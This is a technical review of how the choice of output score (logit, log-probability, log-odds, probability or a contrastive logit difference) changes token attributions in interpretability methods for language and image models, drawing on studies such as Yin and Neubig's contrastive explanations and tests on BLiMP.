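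The log-odds put word 2 ahead, as the probability does. Word 2 raises the probability from 50% to 80%, which changes the odds from 1:1 to 4:1 and adds 1.39 to the log-odds. That is about twice the 0.70 that word 1 adds when word 3 is absent. The log-probability and the log-odds therefore rank the two words differently, even though both are logarithmic.

Erasure ranks the words 3, 2, 1 whether the score is probability, log-probability or log-odds. Deleting word 3 from the full prompt leaves a probability of 0.04, deleting word 2 leaves 0.5, and deleting word 1 leaves 0.8.

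### Averages over background data

SHAP and related methods often replace a missing feature with values from a sample of background data instead of a single baseline. This adds another averaging step, which can change how the features rank. The tutorial on squashing functions applies SHAP to a toy model that adds 1 to the log-odds if feature A is above 0 and 100 if feature B is above 1.5. The input to explain has A = 0 and B = 0, so the model adds neither amount. The background data are 500 random rows.

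About half the rows have A above 0, and 6% have B above 1.5. On the log-odds scale, A therefore scores −0.506 and B scores −6.0. But log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5, so losing B's bonus of 100 lowers the probability by at most 0.5, and only in 6% of the rows. Losing A's bonus usually lowers it by 0.23, and does so in about half the rows. On the probability scale, A scores −0.113 and B scores −0.027, which makes A the more important feature.

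Averaging over rows causes this reversal. In a row where both features' bonuses apply, B has the larger effect on either scale. B's effect is rare but very large, and the probability scale reduces it to a moderate one, so A's more common effect has the larger average on that scale.

*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) measured how often this happens in logistic regression by simulating a million cases with two independent, normally distributed features. For the log-odds, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from its mean. The other feature and the spread of the data don't affect this value, but they do affect the feature's Shapley value for the probability.

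When the two features' contributions to the log-odds had standard deviations of 2 and 1, the most important feature differed between the log-odds and the probability in 3.53% of cases if the average log-odds were 0, and in 5.53% if they were 1. The sign of a score differed in 6.45% and 10.71% of cases, respectively. With standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.01, these differences almost vanished, because the curve that converts log-odds to probability is nearly straight over such a short range.

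The sign can differ because knowing a feature's value reduces uncertainty. In a model whose average log-odds are positive, a feature exactly at its mean has a Shapley value of zero for the log-odds. But uncertainty about the feature pulls the expected probability down towards 0.5, so learning its value raises the expected probability and gives the feature a positive score.

One reason the top feature seldom changes is that the model is simple, with only two features to swap and no interactions between them. In a prompt of several hundred tokens, the ranking could change in many more ways. Kumar and Chandran recommend matching the score to the use, so a bank that estimates its expected default rate should explain the probability, while a bank that accepts or rejects applications should explain the decision.

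The choice of scale can also change the overall ranking of features. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) converted a tree-based model's log-odds attributions to the probability scale and plotted the scores for many predictions together. The most important features ranked differently on the two scales. The paper considers both scales legitimate, since probabilities are often easier to communicate and the model computes log-odds directly.

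### A test on a language model

Nguyen had OLMoE-1B-7B, an openly available language model, answer 120 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset in up to 16 tokens each. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to the logit, the log-probability and the probability of the generated tokens, keeping everything else the same, and compared the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens by Spearman correlation and top-5 overlap. The Spearman correlation is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The top-5 overlap is the share of the five highest-ranked tokens that two rankings have in common.

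| Scores compared | Spearman correlation | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

For comparison, when the model's own earlier words could not receive credit, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.63 and an overlap of 0.56 with the original. By these measures, changing the score altered the ranking about as much as changing which tokens could receive credit.

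Attributions for the log-probability and the probability agreed least, even though the two quantities always rank outputs identically. Nguyen points out that the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the token's probability. This multiplier is the same for every input at a single point, but it varies along a path, so adding up gradients along the path can rank the inputs differently. The effect may be large here because the path starts from embeddings of zeros, where the eventual answer is probably very unlikely. Early parts of the path can then raise the log-probability a great deal while barely changing the probability.

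Numerical error could also explain part of the disagreement. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. As Integrated Gradients moves along the path, the selection of sub-networks changes abruptly, causing jumps in the output that the gradients don't capture, which undermines completeness. When Nguyen checked the totals for the logit on 60 of the questions, the median discrepancy was 56% of the total change with 20 steps along the path, 121% with 50 steps and 47% with 200. Keeping the selection of sub-networks fixed reduced it to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200.

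The paper does not give the number of steps used to compare the scores, or report how much the ranking for a single score changes with the number of steps. If the logit's rankings at 50 and 200 steps had a correlation of only 0.7, a correlation of 0.57 between two different scores would be much less striking. The error from using too few steps may also be larger for the probability, because a probability can rise mostly within a short stretch that a coarse sum samples only once or twice.

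The rankings still carry some information. In Nguyen's tests, deleting tokens in order of attribution beat random orderings for 91% of the generated tokens, and restoring tokens in that order did so for 78%. The discrepancy in the totals was only weakly related to how well a ranking did on these tests.

The experiment is good evidence that the choice of score can matter in a language model, but weaker evidence of how much it matters. It covers only one attribution method, one model and short factual answers. Repeating it with gradient × input would be a useful check, because the log-probability and the probability must then give identical rankings, except for rounding errors. Using a model without a mixture of experts would remove the jumps.

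A small test on images fits the same pattern. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* compares heatmaps for the probability and the log-probability from the image classifier VGG19. The differences were barely visible for Grad-CAM and a close variant, which use the gradient at the actual image. The maps did differ for RSI Grad-CAM, which combines gradients from a series of images between a baseline and the actual one. The paper shows a single example and calls the tests preliminary. For ordinary Grad-CAM, though, the algebra guarantees the result, because all the weights change by the same factor, which disappears when the map is rescaled for display.

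### Flat stretches of the path

If the scores weight the path differently, it matters which parts of the path carry useful information. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) divided the path for the image classifier Inception-v3 into a part where the output was still rising and a part where it had levelled off. The two parts produced very different attributions. The maps from the flat part looked much noisier, but the full Integrated Gradients maps were more similar to them than to those from the rising part.

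A stretch where the output hardly changes can still dominate the result, because individual pixels can have large positive and negative contributions there. Completeness requires only that all the contributions on that stretch add up to almost nothing.

*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) finds a similar contrast using the logit and argues for concentrating the calculation where the logit rises quickly. A logit can therefore also level off along the path, even without a softmax, so switching from the probability to the log-odds does not remove every flat stretch.

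Explaining the probability gives less weight to any stretch where p is close to 1, because the gradient of the probability is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds. This can suppress noise after the probability has levelled off, but it also suppresses real evidence that arrives late, such as a second clue that would have been sufficient without the first. Explaining the log-odds keeps both the noise and the late evidence.

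### Why some methods fit log-odds

Log-odds have a further advantage for methods that split a score into a sum. By Bayes' rule, each independent clue multiplies the odds by a fixed ratio, so it adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. Suppose the odds of an output start at 1:9 and each of three clues multiplies them by 9. The probability goes from 10% to 50%, then 90%, then 98.8%. Each clue adds 2.2 to the log-odds, but the gains in probability are 40, 40 and 8.8 percentage points, with the smallest gain going to whichever clue comes last.

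*From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) shows this exactly for the weighted naive Bayes classifier, which treats features as independent within a class. If the features are also independent within all the other classes taken together, the log-odds of a class are a constant plus one term per feature. The paper also proves that the log-probability never changes by more than the log-odds do, so the differences between two inputs' terms limit how much their log-probabilities can differ.

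Language models do not treat words as independent, but log-odds can still be a convenient target for a simpler model that approximates them. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use this approach to find which sentences in a supplied text led a language model to its response. Their method has three steps:

1. Delete random subsets of the sentences and compute the probability of the original response each time.
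2. Convert each probability to log-odds.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present, and use its weights as the attribution scores.

LASSO fits the weights and pushes most of them to zero, which is suitable because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough to fit the weights for a text of 98 sentences. Two sentences mattered most, and removing both changed the log-odds by about the sum of their separate effects.

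Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose log-odds because they are unbounded, while a linear model fitted to probabilities can predict values below 0 or above 1. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) follows the same procedure for one of the methods it tests, for the same reason. Nguyen lists the score in ContextCite as the joint probability of the response, but ContextCite converts that probability to log-odds before fitting the linear model, which can change the weights.

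For long responses, the log-odds are nearly equal to the log-probability, because the probability of a whole response is a product of many token probabilities and is usually tiny. At p = 0.001, the log-probability is −6.908 and the log-odds are −6.907. The two differ noticeably only for responses that the model is fairly likely to repeat word for word, such as a short factual answer.

The log-odds have no upper or lower limit, which can also be a disadvantage. If deleting a sentence lowers a response's probability from 0.9999 to 0.98, the log-odds fall by 5.3, although a user would almost never notice the difference. The SHAP tutorial recommends the probability for people who care only about changes in the chance of an outcome.

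### Sums over tokens with different confidence

The factor 1 − p can also reorder results when an attribution sums scores over several predictions. This can happen in training-data attribution, because a training document contains many tokens and the model predicts each one with a different confidence.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, trace a model's predictions to its training examples and use the log-odds of the correct output as the model's score. They chose it because the training loss can then be written as

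−log p = log(1 + exp(−log-odds))

This is the loss of a logistic regression with two outcomes, even if the model has a thousand possible outputs, so a standard formula for a training example's influence on a logistic regression applies. The formula multiplies each training example's score by 1 − p, which gives little weight to examples that the model already predicts with confidence.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* finds that using the log-probability can hide the relevant text. In its experiments, Qwen3.5-4B was fine-tuned on invented facts, so the documents that taught each fact were known. After training, the model predicts the key words of a fact with high confidence, so their log-probability gradients are close to zero. Less predictable but irrelevant words then dominate the document's score. Switching to the log-odds moved one correct document from rank 582 of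 1,000 to rank 1, and another from rank 1,499 of 1,500 to rank 12.

In one setting with 50 documents per fact, the simplest gradient method recovered 1% of the correct documents with the log-probability and 35% with the log-odds. Keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised these figures to 30% and 100%. A separate benchmark measured how much factual accuracy dropped after the highest-ranked documents were removed and the model was retrained. For TRAK, using the log-odds and leaving out the factor 1 − p increased this drop from 8% to 40%.

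These gains are for training documents, and the numbers will probably differ for the words of a prompt. But summing log-probability gradients over the tokens of an answer applies the same weighting. A token with a probability of 0.99 gets a factor of 0.01 and one with a probability of 0.5 gets a factor of 0.5, so the prompt words that influence the model's most confident tokens can rank near the bottom. With log-odds, every token in the answer gets a factor of 1.

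## Explaining one output rather than another

The log-odds compare an output with all its alternatives. The person asking often has one alternative in mind, such as the correct answer that a model failed to give. Contrastive attribution explains the difference between two outputs' scores, usually their logits. Evidence that supports both outputs equally cancels out, leaving the evidence that favoured one over the other.

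### Fact and foil

The idea comes from the philosophy of explanation. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveys philosophical and psychological work on everyday explanations and concludes that people who ask "why P?" usually mean "why P rather than Q?". P is what happened, called the fact, and Q is an alternative that didn't happen, called the foil. People often leave the foil unspoken, but the answer depends on it. In Miller's example, "because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed. It doesn't explain why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning, because being hot was a reason to do either.

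Under the philosopher Peter Lipton's Difference Condition, a good explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton illustrates this with the philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. An invitation from Monash explains the choice if Oxford did not invite him. His wish to be near good friends does not, because he had good friends at both.

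Lipton also gives a practical reason for naming a foil. If a car emits black smoke, many causes of the smoke are also causes of the car running, and removing one might only stop the engine. The owner learns more by asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

Van Bouwel and Weber, as Miller reports, object that not every question has a foil. They argue that people ask plain questions when they are curious about how a fact fits into the world, and contrastive ones when something surprises them. A plain question calls for the whole chain of causes. In attribution, an engineer who wants to know which parts of a document a summary drew on may have no other summary in mind, so a logit or log-probability could suit the question better than a contrast.

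The plain question "why P?" can be rephrased as "why P rather than not-P?", which is roughly the question that an attribution of the log-odds answers. According to Miller, Lipton thought that answering this question amounts to listing all the causes of P, and that the question is vague because an event can fail to happen in many ways. It is less vague for a language model, whose probabilities give each alternative a definite weight.

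A contrastive explanation is different from a counterfactual one, which describes a change to the input that would have produced Q. Suppose a model continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". A contrastive explanation might be that the word "dog" favoured "barking" over "crying". A counterfactual explanation might be that the model would have written "crying" if the prompt had mentioned a baby instead. Deleting "dog" might produce neither word, because a third could become the most likely.

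### Contrastive versions of the methods

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, adapted three attribution methods to this kind of question. They define the methods for a model's output in general and give the logit as an example. With logits, a target t and a foil k, the formulas are:

- Gradient norm: φᵢ = ‖∂(zₜ − zₖ)/∂xᵢ‖
- Gradient × input: φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂(zₜ − zₖ)/∂xᵢ
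- Erasure: φᵢ = [zₜ(x) − zₜ(x without i)] − [zₖ(x) − zₖ(x without i)]

For gradient × input and erasure, the contrastive score is the target's score minus the foil's. For the gradient norm, the subtraction has to come before taking the norm. Suppose a token's gradient is (1, 0) for the target and (0, 1) for the foil. Yin and Neubig use the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values, so both gradients have norm 1 and subtracting the norms gives zero. But the gradients point in different directions, and their difference, (1, −1), has norm 2.

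Integrated Gradients and Shapley values also allow subtraction, as long as both sets of scores stay on their original scale. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) instead divides each set by its own length before subtracting. This can prevent equal contributions from cancelling. In the earlier model with two breeds of dog, the logit attributions for fur, marking and grass were (3, 2, 0) for breed A and (3, 0, 0) for breed B. Subtracting them gives (0, 2, 0), so fur drops out. Dividing by the lengths first gives about (−0.17, 0.55, 0), so fur appears to count against breed A.

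The foil also has to stay the same throughout the calculation. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) predicts how changes inside a model affect its answers. It uses the logit of the reference answer minus that of its strongest rival, and fixes both tokens before making any change. Otherwise a different token could become the strongest rival partway through, and the score would jump for that reason alone.

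### Why the normaliser cancels

With a foil, the choice between logits and log-probabilities no longer matters. Both log-probabilities contain the same normaliser, the logarithm of the summed exponentials, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

log pₜ − log pₖ = (zₜ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) − (zₖ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) = zₜ − zₖ

This is true for every input, including the partly erased inputs and the points along a path that some methods use. Any method that takes only f and the inputs must therefore give the same scores for both differences.

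The subtraction also removes any shift that all the logits share, so Srinivas and Fleuret's objection to logit attributions does not apply. The softmax does not cause saturation either, because the derivative of the difference is always 1 with respect to the target's logit, −1 with respect to the foil's and 0 with respect to all others, however confident the model is.

A difference between probabilities is unaffected by shared shifts too, but it can keep other evidence that supports both outputs equally. The gradient of pₜ − pₖ is

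pₜ ∇log pₜ − pₖ ∇log pₖ

and if the foil is unlikely, the second term almost vanishes. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.6, the foil has 0.01, and one word in the prompt adds 1 to both their logits and nothing to the others. The word does nothing to favour the target over the foil, so erasing it leaves the logit difference unchanged. But erasing it lowers the target's probability to 0.359 and the foil's to 0.006. The word's score is 0.241 for the plain probability and 0.237 for the probability difference, so the contrast has removed almost nothing.

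Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, found this in speech translation models. English "curious" has no gender, but in Italian the model must choose between "curioso" and "curiosa". They masked random parts of the recording to find which sounds favoured one form over the other. For English to French, the maps for the probability difference had a correlation of 0.93 with the maps for the plain probability. When they used the score pₜ / (pₜ + pₖ) instead, the correlation fell to 0.33.

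That ratio depends only on the logit difference:

pₜ / (pₜ + pₖ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(zₜ − zₖ)))

Dividing the target's probability by the sum of the target's and foil's probabilities gives the probability that the target would have if the foil were the only alternative. The normaliser cancels in this ratio, but the ratio saturates when one output is much more probable than the other. Conti and colleagues present the probability difference as the standard contrastive score and trace it to Yin and Neubig. Their criticism applies to differences between probabilities, but not to differences between logits.

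### Evidence in separate inputs

A logit difference cancels evidence when a single input part supports both outputs equally. If two different parts supply equal support, one for each output, both keep their scores. Lewis's choice shows how this departs from Lipton's condition. Imagine a model that decides between the universities from four facts:

z_Monash = 3 · (Monash invited him) + 2 · (friends at both) + 1 · (Monash pays more)
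z_Oxford = 3 · (Oxford invited him) + 2 · (friends at both)

If all four facts are true, the logits are 6 for Monash and 5 for Oxford, so the model picks Monash. The contrastive scores are 3 for the Monash invitation, −3 for the Oxford invitation, 1 for the pay and 0 for the friends. The Monash invitation ranks first, but by Lipton's condition it doesn't explain the choice of Monash over Oxford, because Oxford also invited him and only the pay made the difference.

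The scores are closer to Lewis's own account, which Lipton rejected. Lewis held that an explanation of why P rather than Q should cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. The Monash invitation passes that test even when both universities send one, which was one of Lipton's objections to Lewis's account. In a prompt that contains parallel evidence for two answers, the word with the highest contrastive score may therefore be matched by another word that favors the other answer just as strongly. Seeing this requires the negative scores, which the gradient norm doesn't provide.

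### The first tests on language models

Yin and Neubig argue that explanations of language models especially need a foil because each prediction involves many features at once, including part of speech, number, tense and meaning. In their main example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Plain gradient × input usually gives the highest score to the token just before the prediction, which here is "from". That word is followed by a verb ending in "-ing", but it supports "crying" and "walking" just as much as "barking". The explanation points to "dog" when the foil is "crying" and to "stop" when the foil is "walking". The word "stop" suggests that the dog is doing something unwelcome.

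The same thing happens in translation. When a model translates "your" in "You cannot bring your dog here" as the polite French "votre", an explanation of "votre" alone highlights only English words. An explanation of why the model chose "votre" rather than the informal "ton" also highlights "Vous" and "pouvez", the polite forms that the model has already written.

To test this on more than a few examples, Yin and Neubig used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one word makes the difference between a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. They took the grammatical word as the target and the ungrammatical one as the foil. For each type of sentence, they wrote a rule that marks the earlier word that should decide between the two:

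| Phenomenon | Example (target / foil) | Marked word |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun agreement | Many teenagers were helping themselves / herself | teenagers |
| Argument structure | Amanda was respected by some waitresses / picture | respected |
| Determiner and noun | Tracy praises those lucky guys / guy | those |
| Words like "ever" | Even these trucks have often / ever slowed | Even |
| Subject and verb | A sketch of lights doesn't / don't appear | sketch |

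The five phenomena cover 11 of BLiMP's 67 sets of sentences, which BLiMP calls paradigms. (Yin and Neubig give the number as 12 in their text, but their tables list 11.) They measured agreement between the attribution scores and the marked words in three ways:

- The dot product adds up the scores of the marked words.
- "Probes needed" counts how many other words someone would check, in order of score, before reaching a marked one.
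- The mean reciprocal rank averages 1 divided by the rank of the highest-placed marked word, so it is 1 if a marked word always comes first and 0.5 if one always comes second.

The models were GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion. Averaging the published figures over the 11 paradigms gives these mean reciprocal ranks:

| Method | GPT-2, plain | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, plain | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
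|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Erasure | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Random scores | 0.57 | – | 0.57 | – |

Contrast improved every method on both models, though mostly only slightly. The plain scores were hardly better than random scores, which do fairly well because the sentences are short.

The averages combine paradigms with very different results. For pronouns that must match a person's gender, contrast raised the figure for gradient × input on GPT-2 from 0.47 to 0.79. For nouns that directly follow "this" or "those", it lowered the figure from 0.98 to between 0.5 and 0.6. When an adjective came in between, as in "those lucky guys", contrast raised the figure from about 0.35 to between 0.45 and 0.48.

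Yin and Neubig found that for most methods, contrast helped more when the marked word was further from the prediction. They suggest that contrastive explanations are better at capturing decisions that need long-range context. But the average distances in their data range only from one token to about four. The pattern could also arise because plain scores tend to favour the last token. When that token is the marked word, a plain score that always picks it looks nearly perfect, and contrast can only make the result worse.

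### Can people predict the model better?

Yin and Neubig also ran a study with 10 graduate students in machine learning. The students saw the start of a sentence and two possible next words, and guessed which word GPT-2 had given the higher probability. Some word pairs came from BLiMP, and others were words that GPT-2 often confuses, such as "son" and "brother". Each student judged 40 sentences for each of 10 word pairs, for 4,000 guesses in total. GPT-2 was right in half the sentences, so a student who always guessed the correct word would have scored 50%.

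| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Correct guesses when the model was wrong | Explanation judged useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient × input, plain | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient × input, contrastive | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, plain | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

After adjusting for differences between students and word pairs, Yin and Neubig estimate that contrast improved accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, with a borderline p-value of 0.050. It more clearly increased how often students found an explanation useful, by 6.3 points. When the model was wrong, which is when an explanation would be most valuable, students performed at about chance with any type of explanation or none. The task also suits contrastive scores because it asks people to choose between two given words.

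### Foils that share an explanation

If the foil determines which evidence matters, foils that differ from the target in the same way should produce similar explanations. Yin and Neubig tested this by taking the 10 most frequent words in each major part of speech as targets and the 10,000 most frequent vocabulary items as foils. For each target, they used 500 Wikipedia sentences to compute contrastive scores against every foil, then clustered foils with similar scores.

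Many of the groups correspond to grammatical distinctions. With "he" as the target, one group contains "she", "her", "herself" and "hers". With "page", one consists mostly of plural nouns such as "tabs", "icons" and "doors". The target "black" has one group of colours and another of nationalities and regions. Embedding similarity alone doesn't explain these groups, since the nearest neighbours of "she" include "he", "they" and "it".

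The groups also help explain some mistakes. When GPT-2 chose a pronoun of the wrong gender, the influential words were often gender-neutral names or other people's names and pronouns. This part of the work relies on selected examples, however. Yin and Neubig also looked for a group of foils that separated singular pronouns from plural ones but did not find one.

### Splitting the logit difference directly

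Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, avoid gradients and erasure by splitting the logit difference into the amounts that each token's representation adds. This is possible because the final hidden state is a sum of the outputs of all the layers, so each logit is a sum too. Each attention block's output is in turn a sum of contributions from the token positions it reads. The steps are:

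1. For each layer and position, compute how much the attention block adds to the target's logit.
2. Work out what share of each position's content came from each input token, because earlier layers have already mixed the tokens together.
3. Multiply the amounts by the shares and add them up for each input token.
4. Do the same for the foil and subtract.

In an illustration by Ferrando and colleagues, two positions add 10 and 4 to a logit. The word "upon" makes up half of the first position's content and a quarter of the second's, so its score is 10 · ½ + 4 · ¼ = 6. They call this method ALTI-Logit. A simpler version, called Logit, skips the second step and assumes that each position still represents its own token. In both versions, the token scores do not sum to the full logit difference because they leave out the contribution of the feed-forward blocks, which Ferrando and colleagues study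 separately.

They tested the methods on nine BLiMP paradigms and two other datasets. One contains sentences where other nouns separate the subject from its verb, and the other contains sentences such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", where the right continuation is "Evelyn". Across versions of GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM with up to 1.5 billion parameters, both methods matched the marked words better than contrastive gradients and contrastive erasure. ALTI-Logit did best on subject-verb agreement, where the marked word is often far from the prediction.

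All the methods in this comparison were contrastive, so it doesn't test whether contrast helps, but it does show that the choice of method matters a great deal even when the explained quantity is fixed. For one choice between "has" and "have", ALTI-Logit identified the subject, "report", while the gradient norm, gradient × input and erasure missed it and disagreed with each other.

Ferrando and colleagues also found that the marked words added less to the logit difference when the model preferred the ungrammatical word. This connects the scores to the model's behaviour, but some connection is expected because the scores are parts of the difference that determines which word the model prefers.

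### A test that suits contrast

BLiMP supplies the foil, and the rules mark only the words that decide between the target and the foil. A plain score measures each word's influence on the target without comparing it to the foil, so it can be right about the model and still do badly on this test. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "helping" may well have raised the probability of "themselves" by calling for an object. Highlighting "helping" still counts as a mistake on this test because the word supports "herself" just as much. The results are good evidence that contrastive scores are better at explaining why a model preferred one word to another, but they don't show that plain scores are bad at explaining why it predicted a word at all.

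The marked words are also the ones a grammarian would cite, and a model may rely on something else. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh argue that the tests by Yin and Neubig and by Ferrando and colleagues therefore measured whether explanations are plausible to people rather than faithful to the model. Ferrando and colleagues dropped two of the BLiMP paradigms because, in a sentence such as "Many people have hidden away", the model could get the plural from "many" as easily as from "people", but the rule marks only "people".

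The rule for "ever" is more doubtful. "Even these trucks have ever slowed" is wrong because it lacks a word such as "not", and an attribution cannot score a word that is not in the input. Yin and Neubig's rule marks "Even" instead. On GPT-Neo, plain erasure almost always ranked "Even" first, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.96, and contrast lowered this to 0.56. It is hard to say which score is better.

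### Tests that change the input

A fairer test is to change the input and observe the model's output, without relying on marked words. In the speech translation study, Conti and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring parts of the recording and checked whether the model still produced one of the two gendered forms. When the scores were based on the probability difference, it did so in fewer than 20% of cases after they deleted 2% of the recording. With the ratio, they could delete 20% and the model still produced one of the forms in more than 30% of cases. The maps for the probability difference were nearly the same as the plain ones, so this is close to a comparison of plain and contrastive scores. It suggests that the plain maps highlighted sounds the model needed to produce the word at all.

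Attributing the ratio also identified sounds that affected gender. Deleting the top 5% turned more than 70% of the feminine forms masculine, counting only those that still appeared in either gender. The rate of change from masculine to feminine levelled off at about 30%, perhaps because the masculine is the model's default and no particular sound triggers it.

For text, the evidence is weaker. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (*Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models*, 2024) used the same 11 BLiMP paradigms on five models, but ignored the marked words. They replaced every token with a blank, restored the tokens from the highest-scoring to the lowest, and recorded the target's probability relative to the foil's. A good ranking should restore the preference for the target early, giving a high average.

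| Method | GPT-2 | BLOOM | LLaMA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, plain | 63.7% | 62.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradient norm, contrastive | 63.7% | 63.9% | 59.8% |
| Gradient × input, contrastive | 64.7% | 65.2% | 59.7% |

Contrastive scores had little or no advantage, even though the test measures a contrast. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the foil, because Integrated Gradients, which was used without one, may be a better method than the other two. A new contrastive method by Feng and colleagues, which tracks how the prediction changes as the model processes more of the prompt, scored between 62.8% and 70.5% on these models, depending on the model and version.

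Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used contrastive scores to search for counterfactuals. They had the language model Gemma-2b classify texts, masked the words with the highest contrastive scores, and had a second model fill the gaps to change the label to the foil. They considered scores better if fewer words had to be masked. On short film reviews, with one of the second models, they masked an average of 34% of the words with the gradient norm, 36% with erasure and 41% with gradient × input, compared with 45% with random scores. Integrated Gradients and a Shapley-based method did no better than random.

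Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh rescaled the scores of only those two methods before subtracting, which may have brought back shared evidence. They also used only five steps for Integrated Gradients, which is another possible reason. They did not test plain scores, so their results don't show how much the foil contributed.

No one appears to have published a repeat of Yin and Neubig's comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest work is *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which explained the logit difference between wrong and correct tokens in Qwen3 and Olmo-3 models and found the explanations informative for some failures but not others. A direct test would apply one method, such as gradient × input, to both the logit and the logit difference on a current model, then check which ranking better identifies the words whose replacement changes the model's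 prediction from the target to the foil.

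## Choosing the foil, or contrasting with every alternative

Changing the foil in a contrastive attribution can change which input ranks first. In the three-input model, the outputs were two breeds of dog (A and B) and a teapot (C). The gradient of z_A − z_B is (0, 2, 0), so the whole attribution goes to the marking. The gradient of z_A − z_C is (3, 2, 2), so fur ranks first. Both attributions are correct, but they explain different contrasts. People who have no particular alternative in mind can attribute the log-probability, which contrasts the output with all its alternatives at once.

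### Close and distant foils

The plain logit attribution for breed A was (3, 2, 0), and using the teapot as the foil barely changes it. A distant foil shares little evidence with the target, so subtracting its scores removes little. The subtraction still cancels any shift common to all the logits, and it adds credit for any input that counted against the foil, such as the grass.

ImageNet's 1,000 classes leave 999 possible foils for every prediction. In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) computed a contrastive Grad-CAM map for each foil, using a photograph of a bull mastiff and a cat. They report that most foils, such as "golf ball" and "minibus", gave the same map, which highlighted the dog's face. Plain Grad-CAM also highlighted the face. When the foil was "boxer", a similar breed, the map highlighted the snout.

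They did not subtract logits directly. They used the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with the foil k as the correct label, which is the gradient of −log pₖ:

Σⱼ pⱼ ∇zⱼ − ∇zₖ

If the model gives the target t nearly all the probability, the sum is close to ∇zₜ, and the result is close to the gradient of the logit difference. When the prediction is less certain, the result can differ considerably from that gradient.

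### Foils for real mistakes

When a model makes a mistake, the natural foil is the correct answer. In generated text, though, an answer can run to hundreds of tokens, and someone has to find the point where it went wrong. Tan and colleagues did this for failures of two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on four benchmarks:

1. Find the first token that departs from a correct answer. Four language models each propose one, and people check the cases where at least two of them agree.
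2. Go down the model's ten most likely tokens at that point and take the first that would lead to a more correct continuation. If there is none, search the top ten of a larger Qwen3 model, and if that fails too, choose a token by hand.
3. Keep the pair only if substituting the foil really does put the answer right, and if the wrong token's logit is more than 1 above the foil's.

The runner-up may lead to the same mistake in different words, so it can be a poor foil even though it is easier to choose. The logit gap threshold of 1 means that the wrong token was at least 2.7 times as likely as the foil. Smaller gaps could be rounding errors, because running a model at lower numerical precision can change logits by about 0.5.

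Most failures did not yield a usable pair:

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Usable pairs | No suitable foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 67.3% |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks as an agent | 300 | 17.0% | 68% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 36.8% |

The lack of a foil was the main obstacle on every benchmark except EvalPlus, where 43.3% of failures had no identifiable first wrong token. The published percentages for each stage don't quite add up to the overall rates. The remaining cases are mistakes that a single token could have prevented, which are the failures best suited to this kind of contrast. The results therefore exclude errors that build up gradually or that the model would have made whatever token came next.

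For each surviving case, Tan and colleagues applied LRP to the logit difference and recorded whether the input scores alone revealed the problem, only a graph of how relevance moved between the model's layers revealed it, or neither did. The input scores were enough in most cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, but a substantial fraction of the MATH cases remained unexplained. In one example, the model had written "(1.0175)^20 ≈ 1.4" and continued with a 0 instead of a 1. This is an arithmetic mistake, which scores for the words of the prompt can do little to explain.

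Where the scores were informative, the most common pattern was too little weight on a relevant word. One IFEval prompt is a request for an itinerary for Japan in Shakespearean style, without commas. Qwen3-0.6B began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma, although "and" would have followed the rule. The word "commas" in the prompt should have had a negative score, as evidence against writing one. Its score was negative in the 4-billion-parameter model but not in Qwen3-0.6B.

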